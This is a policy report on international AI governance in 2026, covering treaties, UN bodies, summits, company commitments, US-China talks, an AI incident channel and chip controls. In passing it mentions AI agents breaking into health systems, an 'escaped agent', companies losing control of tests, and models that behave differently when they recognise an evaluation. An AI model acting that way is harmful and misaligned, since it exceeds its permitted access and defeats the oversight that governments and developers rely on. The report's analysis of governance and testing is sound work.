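International law already forbids a state from knowingly allowing others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1949, after two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in 1946 and more than forty sailors died. The court decided that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. By the same principle, a government might be held responsible if it learned that a company on its soil was running AI agents inside a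 foreign health system and did nothing.

Much depends on the word "knowingly". OpenAI is a private company, and a state is not automatically responsible for what private companies do. In the Australian case, it would matter when American officials found out and whether they then took reasonable steps. States also disagree about whether this duty binds them online. In 2015 a UN group of government experts included it in a list of voluntary norms, writing that states "should not" knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts with computers.

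Some treaties are more specific. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop biological weapons and obliges them to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so, whether or not an AI model helps. A government that let companies release models that guide amateurs through making a pathogen would arguably be failing in that duty, although no court has considered the point. The laws of war cover military AI, which the EU's AI Act leaves out. Commanders may not attack civilians, even if an AI system picks the target.

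Checking and enforcement of existing international rules are weak. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Albania lost its case at the court in 1949 and did not settle the compensation it owed until the 1990s. The rules also apply mainly after harm has happened or when it is imminent. None of them clearly requires a government to have a model tested before its developer trains a more powerful one.

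### The Council of Europe's convention

The first treaty specifically on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU. Albania signed most recently, in June. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026.

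The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Once both conditions are met, there is a wait of at least three months. Even if four more signatories, including three member states, had ratified in the first week of December 2026, the convention would have entered into force only on 1 April 2027. Until it enters into force, it creates no duties beyond the usual one of not defeating its purpose.

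China has not signed the treaty and is not eligible to do so. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member countries that helped draft the text may sign. Other countries can join only once the treaty is in force, and only if they are invited with the unanimous consent of the parties. The two leading AI powers therefore could not easily use this treaty to make rules for each other.

#### What it would oblige states to do

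A party must make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its life cycle. It must have laws or other measures on transparency, privacy, discrimination and accountability, and a way for people to complain when AI has seriously affected their rights. It must also have methods for finding and reducing risks, including, "where appropriate", tests before first use. Finally, it must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, though the treaty does not name any.

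These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, including nearly all developers of advanced AI, the rule is looser. Each party must "address" the risks these companies create, but may either apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". In their declarations, Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act, so ratifying the treaty changed little for companies in Europe, which had to obey the act anyway.

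The exemptions are broad:

- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use are outside it, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

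Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law doubts that anyone could enforce the duties, because they are so broad and so "fraught with caveats". SecurityWeek, which quotes her, adds that a government can call almost anything a matter of national security when tensions are high. The criticism is fair for the security exemption, but the research exemption is narrower than the one in the AI Act. If an agent broke into a health portal during testing, it could well interfere with somebody's privacy, and the treaty would then apply to the testing.

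#### Who would check

Each party would have to set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and would report on its own measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports would go to a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states in the treaty, which can discuss problems and make recommendations. States that disagree about what the treaty means settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose. There are no inspectors or fines, and no court has automatic authority over disputes. A state can leave with about three months' notice.

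States often accept a weak first treaty in the hope of strengthening it later, and this convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. But an amendment to the convention takes effect only when every party has accepted it, which makes amending it much harder than tightening limits under the Montreal Protocol. If AI keeps advancing as quickly as it has since 2024, the convention will probably be useful mainly as a common vocabulary for national laws, and any detailed rules on advanced models will be in a separate protocol.

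### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN's two new AI bodies have the widest membership but almost no power. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews research for governments. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 member states discuss the subject with companies and civil society.

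The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent governments or employers. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The resolution requires the panel's summary report to be relevant to policy without recommending specific policies, and it excludes military AI from the panel's scope.

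The panel published its preliminary report shortly before the Dialogue first met, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the panel covered seven areas and warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to wait, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026).

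Governments are not required to do anything in particular after hearing this. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's mandate, which is to discuss cooperation, share good practice and hold open discussions. Its prominent aims include supporting development goals and narrowing digital divides. It has no mandate to negotiate rules. Safety was one of four themes in Geneva, along with opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University (2026). Its researchers in Shanghai describe the panel as supplying a factual baseline and the Dialogue as a place to discuss policy on an equal footing.

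States did not set these bodies up to regulate, so it would be unfair to judge them for failing to do so. They can offer evidence that rival states both trust, and a panel drawn from every region is a better source of it than one government's institute. But the American vote against the panel is a bad sign, since the United States would have to be persuaded by that evidence too. And because delegates meet only once a year, the models they discuss in New York may be three or four generations beyond those in the panel's first report.

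### Principles and codes among like-minded countries

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. By then 47 governments had adhered to them, counting the EU as one. Under the principles, those who build and use AI should respect human rights and make systems transparent, safe and accountable, and governments should invest in research and prepare workers for change. The principles are a recommendation and are not legally binding. The OECD reviews what governments have done about them, but a government that has done little faces no penalty.

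The OECD's AI principles have been influential. In June 2019 the G20, whose members include China, Russia and India, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD text. The Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act both define an AI system in terms close to the OECD's. A shared definition is useful because it helps laws in different countries cover the same things. But the principles that China, Russia and the United States could all endorse in 2019 would not have stopped any of them from building an AI system.

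The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, is aimed more directly at advanced AI. It lists eleven actions for developers to take, including finding and reducing risks before and after release, publishing what their systems can and cannot do, and protecting models from theft. The code is voluntary, but since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme for it. A company fills in a long questionnaire on how it manages risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

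This gives customers, journalists and regulators something to compare, and a false answer might get a company into trouble under consumer or securities law at home. But participation is voluntary, companies describe themselves, and the OECD does not check their answers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that G7 leaders invited the heads of frontier AI companies to join them at Évian in the summer of 2026. The invitation suggests that the G7 still relies heavily on persuading these companies.

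### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Governments have held four large summits to try to bring rival governments and companies together. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together but did not agree on any rules.

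The most concrete promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 came from companies. Sixteen developers, and later twenty, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, describing which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as its models approached them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

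The agenda widened at the Paris summit of February 2025, which gave more weight to investment, jobs and public benefit. About sixty countries signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, some ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration. It supports secure and trustworthy AI and spreading the benefits, through voluntary measures. The summits have gained signatures as their texts have become less demanding, though it is hard to say whether the texts became vaguer to attract governments or because governments had lost interest in safety.

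No summit has a permanent body that checks what happened to the previous summit's promises. Guey and colleagues score each arrangement from 0 to 5, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Bletchley and Seoul get 2 points, the Council of Europe's convention gets 4 and the AI Act gets 5. The score measures formal structure, so a high score doesn't guarantee results. A single meeting can also sometimes change what governments do. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute around the time of Bletchley, and other countries soon followed.

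### Did companies keep their promises?

The Seoul commitments are a fairly good test of compliance because they had a deadline. By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, twelve of the twenty signatories had published safety frameworks, according to the evaluation group METR, though xAI's was a draft. Most signatories, including nearly all of the leading American ones, had therefore done what they promised, and the large minority that missed the deadline faced no consequences.

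Publishing a framework is also easier than applying it. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety document on it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, which include being open about how a company applies its framework. Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments set no deadline for publication, and nobody was responsible for deciding who was right.

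Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked more systematically whether companies had kept the promises they made at the White House in 2023. They scored the sixteen companies that eventually signed, using what each had disclosed publicly by around the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Those companies may have guarded their models and kept the arrangements private for security, but outsiders could not tell. The commitments that companies signed at the White House in September 2026 are too recent for a similar assessment.

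Voluntary promises can still prepare the way for law. California's law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state. Several companies had been publishing such protocols since 2023, so it was hard for them to argue that this was impossible. The European code of practice also includes a safety framework much like the one in the Seoul text. In both places, a company that breaks its promises may now face a penalty, not just embarrassment.

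### The network of AI institutes

The government bodies that test advanced models have their own network, launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their own names.

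Members run joint tests to find out whether they get the same results. In one exercise, published in July 2025, they tested AI agents in several languages for problems such as leaking private information and helping with fraud. A treaty that limits dangerous abilities would need a way to measure them that gives the same result in every country, but small differences in how testers set up a model, or how many attempts they give it, can change its score a good deal.

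Membership in the network requires very little of an institute, which need not run any particular test, share all its findings or act on a bad result. Several institutes also depend on developers to give them access voluntarily. China is not a member, which limits the network's ability to create a shared standard of measurement between rivals, even if its scientists publish everything.

### China's proposed organisation

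China has offered an alternative to the Western-led groups. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with headquarters in Shanghai. Any sovereign state could join, whatever its political system. The organization would emphasize access to AI, training and help for countries that are falling behind, although the accompanying action plan also lists safety and controllability among its principles.

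The organisation was still only a proposal in June 2026, when Guey and colleagues published their comparison. They gave it 1 point out of 5 for machinery, tying it with two declarations for the lowest score in the set. It had a name, a host city and a purpose, but no public rules on who would pay or how members would vote, so it required nothing of anyone. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they are frank about this weakness.

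They argue that WAICO is important because it would combine membership open to every state, no test of political values and an agenda that puts development first, which no existing organisation for AI governance does. The Western-led bodies mostly admit countries that share certain values, and concentrate on rights and safety. Of the eight Western-led arrangements compared, six score 0 out of 2 on closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and the other two score 1. A government in Africa or South-East Asia that wants data centres and engineers may see little benefit in a declaration about catastrophic risk.

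This finding calls for some caution. The researchers coded WAICO from a founding statement but compared it with treaties and laws that negotiators had already revised. Almost all organisations look open and generous before they have a budget. The researchers also left out the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with universal membership that works on digital divides, because it does not make general rules for AI. If WAICO is mainly a training and investment programme, it will look rather similar to the ITU.

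### The arrangements compared

The table is current as of late 2026, except for the WAICO entry, which dates from June. It leaves out bilateral arrangements, such as the AI incident channel that the United States and China have agreed to set up.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What it asks of them | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states; covers foreign companies active in the EU | Providers of advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | The AI Office, for general-purpose models | Orders to correct the problem; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
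| General international law | All states, plus the members of particular treaties | Not knowingly to allow serious harm to other states from their territory | Courts, if both states accept their authority | Possible compensation, often after many years |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified; not in force | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | National bodies and a meeting of the parties, once in force | Discussion and negotiation |
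| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; 193 states | Nothing beyond taking part | Nobody | Nothing |
| OECD principles | 47 adherents at the 2024 revision | Promote safe, transparent and accountable AI | The OECD reviews progress | Nothing formal |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Companies that choose to take part | Manage risks and report on how they do so | The OECD publishes the companies' own answers | Bad publicity |
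| Summit commitments | Different states each time; 20 companies for the Seoul commitments | Companies publish safety frameworks and hold back models whose risks they cannot control | Outside researchers, unofficially | Bad publicity |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members | Cooperate on testing methods | The members themselves | Nothing |
| WAICO | Not yet set up; open to any state | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

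## How far do American and Chinese policies stand in the way?

The United States and China matter more than other states to any rule on advanced AI, because most of the companies it would have to restrain are American or Chinese. In early December 2026 the strongest public models came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best models that anyone could download came from China. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable new models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones.

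Chinese models have been catching up with American ones. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in September. The gap was 15% earlier in the year. Scores tend to bunch together as models approach full marks, so the estimate may understate the American lead.

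The American lead in computing power is larger. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the capacity in its survey of AI supercomputers and China about 15%, though the survey covered only a minority of such machines. American companies, above all Nvidia, also design most of the best AI chips, which are made in Taiwan. The American government can therefore restrict other countries' AI development in a way no other government can.

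A rule that both the United States and China accepted would cover most frontier AI development. If one refused, the other would have to hold back alone, and in the two-state game a state does that only when it expects a disaster to be extremely harmful.

### What each government says it wants

Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called all AI "super intelligence", or SI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), President Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, so a US government statement about SI may be about much less capable systems.

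The administration is willing to talk to China about AI but does not want an international body to govern it. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In November Trump told the leaders of the 21 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) economies that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

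Trump rejects global AI regulation mainly because of innovation and the race with China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports his warning that regulation could hamper innovation, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he wants unrestricted development to keep the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the negotiation with China, argues that this lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks.

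The argument from leadership has some merit, because a country that is well ahead can slow down and test its systems without falling behind. But its companies must choose to do so, and OpenAI reportedly rushed its tests even though no Chinese developer was ahead of it.

China's government says it wants shared rules. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for common governance rules and technical standards, a year after China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization. In September a journalist asked whether talks with the United States would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, though China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The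 two governments therefore disagree about where to make rules as well as whether to make them.

China may have good reasons to favour shared rules because it is behind. They would give it a say over a technology that American companies lead, and a limit on the most capable models would affect those companies first. But the same limit could keep Chinese developers in second place, especially if American chip controls stayed in force. China also wants to catch up, and none of the statements above includes a limit it would accept on its own companies.

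Each side has suspected that calls for restraint are a trick. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that stricter regulation of frontier AI was needed and required cooperation between the United States and China, but he also warned against letting China become the dominant AI power. Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes both reactions and notes that the rhetoric has since become less hostile. Similar suspicions would probably return if anyone proposed a specific limit, because the two countries are at different stages and almost any limit would hold one back more than the other.

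### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Xi and President Biden agreed to them the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

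The United States and China did agree on one narrow point. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States had already made the same promise without China in 2022. The Lima statement included no way to check compliance and probably did not require either country to change its plans, but it showed that the two governments could put the same statement about AI and weapons in writing.

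Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The first meeting, in Beijing in May, produced little public detail on AI. The leaders agreed to build what both governments call a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", and they chartered boards to manage trade and investment. In July a Chinese spokesman said his government was willing to implement the "important consensus" the leaders had reached on AI. His remarks, as reported in Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026), did not explain what that consensus was.

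Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced more. Before the visit, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Stan reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

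The two governments announced that they had established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought such steps could keep problems from escalating.

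On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to let the two countries exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He said they also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between them.

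### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. American officials afterwards described two further points of agreement on AI.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This is a change from September, when Trump was reluctant to add any guardrails. But a guardrail could mean anything from a ban on certain experiments to published advice, and until the two sides define it, nobody can tell whether either is keeping to it.

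Bessent described the other point to CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human involved.

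The word "major" matters a lot. Some ships have defensive guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about any military decision might forbid them, but a rule about major operations probably would not. "Involved" is vague too. An officer who approves a list of five hundred targets in ten minutes is involved but has hardly checked them. The 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it was clearer about which decision humans had to control.

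Trump's remarks on guardrails and his speech against global regulation came on the same day, but they need not contradict each other. He may accept a small agreement with Xi while rejecting rules written or enforced by an international body, which would fit Kratsios's distinction between dialogue and governance. If so, even successful talks with China might not lead to the kind of institution that many supporters of international rules want.

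### How the official accounts differ

The two governments described their September agreement in nearly the same words, differing mainly in terminology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", while *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, called the new talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention minimum guardrails or military decisions. The agency's longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), also reports that Trump asked for more cooperation on agricultural products, energy and super intelligence, in that order.

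| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump said both leaders favoured them, without a definition | Absent from Xinhua's reports on Shenzhen |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said the leaders agreed on this | Xi's general statement that AI must stay under human control |
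| Next step after Shenzhen | Bessent pointed to the G20 in Miami | An action plan for "strategic stability", with no AI measures named |

Leaving the military point out of a Chinese report does not amount to denying it, because official accounts of such meetings are selective and Chinese officials may not want to discuss military plans in public. Xi may also have said something general about human control that Bessent took as a commitment. Until the Chinese government confirms the point, the only evidence for it is the word of one American official. The September results are much firmer evidence, because both governments published them.

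None of these points is part of a treaty. A fact sheet in which a government says it "agreed" to something is written for the press and creates no duty that a court could enforce.

### What the incident channel lacks

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and the traffic came from an American data centre, Chinese officials would need to know quickly whether somebody had ordered an attack or a company had lost control of a test. A trusted message from the American government could stop them from retaliating for an accident, and a technical description of the agent might help the hospital stop it.

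Officials on both sides have to know when to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what kind of notice each side would give. The public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and whether someone would be on duty at night. They do not require either side to reply to an alert, investigate it or shut down the system that caused it.

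The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific about their hotline in June 1963. Their memorandum described the cable's route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end, and each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The AI channel could develop in the same way, and two months is not long to work out such details. But a telephone line alone does not guarantee that the two sides will talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

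A government also cannot warn anyone about an incident until it learns of it, and OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare intrusion even to the country affected. If American companies are not required to report such events promptly to their own government, officials in Washington may have nothing to pass on. China would face the same problem with its companies. The channel therefore depends on national reporting rules that the two leaders have not promised to make.

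Both sides may hesitate to use the channel even if they have the information. A government that reports an escaped agent admits that one of its companies lost control, and it may reveal what the company's newest model can do. If it reports a break-in, it shows where its defences are weak. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with "selective sharing" about a few incidents, including some that are already public. China Daily quotes him as saying that the two sides could build on this "piecemeal solution". Starting this way would give officials practice in exchanging warnings before they had to send an embarrassing one.

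### The White House Accord

The Trump administration accepts some safety measures. On 29 September, days after Xi left Washington, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

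The deadlines make the accord easier to judge than the "minimum guardrails" from Shenzhen. In January anyone will be able to ask the six companies which auditors they hired. The usefulness of the audits will depend on what the auditors may inspect and whether anyone outside the company sees the results.

The accord could help or hinder an international agreement. If it works, it will give American officials tested standards that they could discuss with China, and American companies will be used to outside checks. But it could also be used to argue that the United States needs nothing more. The commitments cover no Chinese company, so they cannot reassure an American president who fears that restraint at home will let China get ahead.

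### Chip controls and the price of cooperation

The two countries' most persistent conflict over AI is about chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In December 2025 Trump relaxed the policy and said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also apply to chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

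After the summit, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". He said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply, although he thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

China has long argued that US chip controls hold its companies back. From its point of view, the United States is asking for cooperation on safety while trying to keep China from building competitive systems. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official report of his September talks with Trump, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said that the right course was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", though he did not mention chips by name.

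Supporters of the controls can answer that restricting chips makes AI safer. Developers with fewer chips train large models more slowly, which could give American companies a longer lead and less reason to cut corners on safety. The controls also keep some computing power away from China's armed forces. It is hard to tell how well the controls have worked. Chinese models have come close to American ones on benchmarks despite the controls, but they might have pulled ahead without them.

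The controls also make diplomacy harder. They give China a reason to see safety proposals as another way to hold it back, and to build a chip industry that the United States cannot influence. If China succeeds, an offer of chips in return for joining an agreement will be less attractive. The timing in November made this tension obvious but did not stop the summit. Both governments seem able to argue about chips and talk about safety in the same week, at least while the talks require little of them.

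Trade also takes up the leaders' attention. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen says that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They have tariff cuts to settle, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January. They may spend little time on AI, which the American hosts have already asked the G20 to leave alone.

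### Is agreement impossible, or only narrow?

On one reading of this record, rivalry makes binding rules impossible for now. Trump has rejected global regulation, and each government has suspected the other of using safety concerns against it. A treaty would also need the consent of two thirds of the US Senate. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at a Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI. He said that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need, and he thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

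On another reading, rivals can agree on narrow dangers they share, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. They agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, only eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. That August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections.

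The Cold War also shows the danger of agreements that nobody can check. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. AI is in some ways harder to monitor than nuclear or biological weapons. Companies develop most of it, and satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is serving customers or training a dangerous model. The superpowers also had a clearer idea of the danger, since both had tested nuclear weapons and seen what they did to two Japanese cities. Governments have no comparable shared experience of an AI disaster.

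These differences matter most for limits on development and less for warnings, because a state can benefit from an alert without knowing everything the other is building. They also matter less for some technical work. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke at the same event as Lewis, proposed exchanges on how to test for loss of control, including how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. Each country would want its own developers to know how to do this, and neither would have to accept a limit in return. Such exchanges carry some risk, because methods for testing a model can also help improve it.

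Sheehan hoped that the next round would turn the talks into a "structured ongoing dialogue", and that the two sides would find a way to communicate about cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible for November. By early December the governments had agreed on a dialogue and a communication channel, but had not published a schedule for the dialogue or operating rules for the channel.

Both readings can be right about different kinds of agreement. The events of 2026 suggest that a narrow agreement is possible, since the two governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents despite disagreeing about chips, Taiwan and the role of the United Nations. Those events give very little reason to expect a binding limit on advanced AI before Trump's presidency ends in January 2029, and a later president might not want one either. A serious accident could make both governments willing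 to accept a limit sooner, but it could also make each blame the other, particularly if the warning channel is not working at the time.

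## Why are international institutions slow to act?

Ovadya's complaint in 2023 was partly about speed. Earlier treaties on dangerous technologies give some idea of how fast states can move.

| Arrangement | First serious proposal | Signature | Entry into force | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs nuclear safeguards | 1953, President Eisenhower at the UN | 1956 | 1957 | 3 | 4 |
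| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958, Ireland at the UN | 1968 | 1970 | 10 | 12 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968, start of talks in Geneva | 1993 | 1997 | 25 | 29 |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | 1981, UN decision to start drafting | 1985 | 1988 | 4 | 7 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals | 1983, Nordic proposal for limits | 1987 | 1989 | 4 | 6 |

The starting dates are open to argument. The IAEA took eleven years to set up, counting from 1946, when the United States first put a plan for international control of atomic energy to the UN. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts from a scientific warning about ozone in 1974, which means the Montreal Protocol took fifteen years. An organisation may also exist for a long time before it can do much. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI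 governance* that the IAEA gained substantial powers only after states had concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

AI has changed a great deal in much less time. By METR's measure, the best public models in December 2024 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take an expert some 40 minutes. By November 2026 they could do the same for tasks that take about a working week, roughly sixty times as long. The shortest time from proposal to entry into force in the table is four years. At the latest pace, task length would double about thirteen more times in that period, from a working week to more than 150 years of work. This calculation is not a forecast, but negotiators who started today would have little idea what their treaty would cover by the time it applied.

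Slowness does less damage when the technology a treaty covers changes little. The physics of enriching uranium was much the same in 1970 as in 1958. General wording can also help a treaty cover later developments. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical made or kept as a weapon, so it covers poisons invented after it was signed in 1993. States could write a duty to report AI incidents in similarly general terms, but this would be harder for a limit based on a test score or an amount of computing power.

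### Why the ozone agreement was quick

The ozone treaties protect the layer of the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The main threat came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The Vienna Convention set no limits on CFCs. States signed a protocol limiting them thirty months later.

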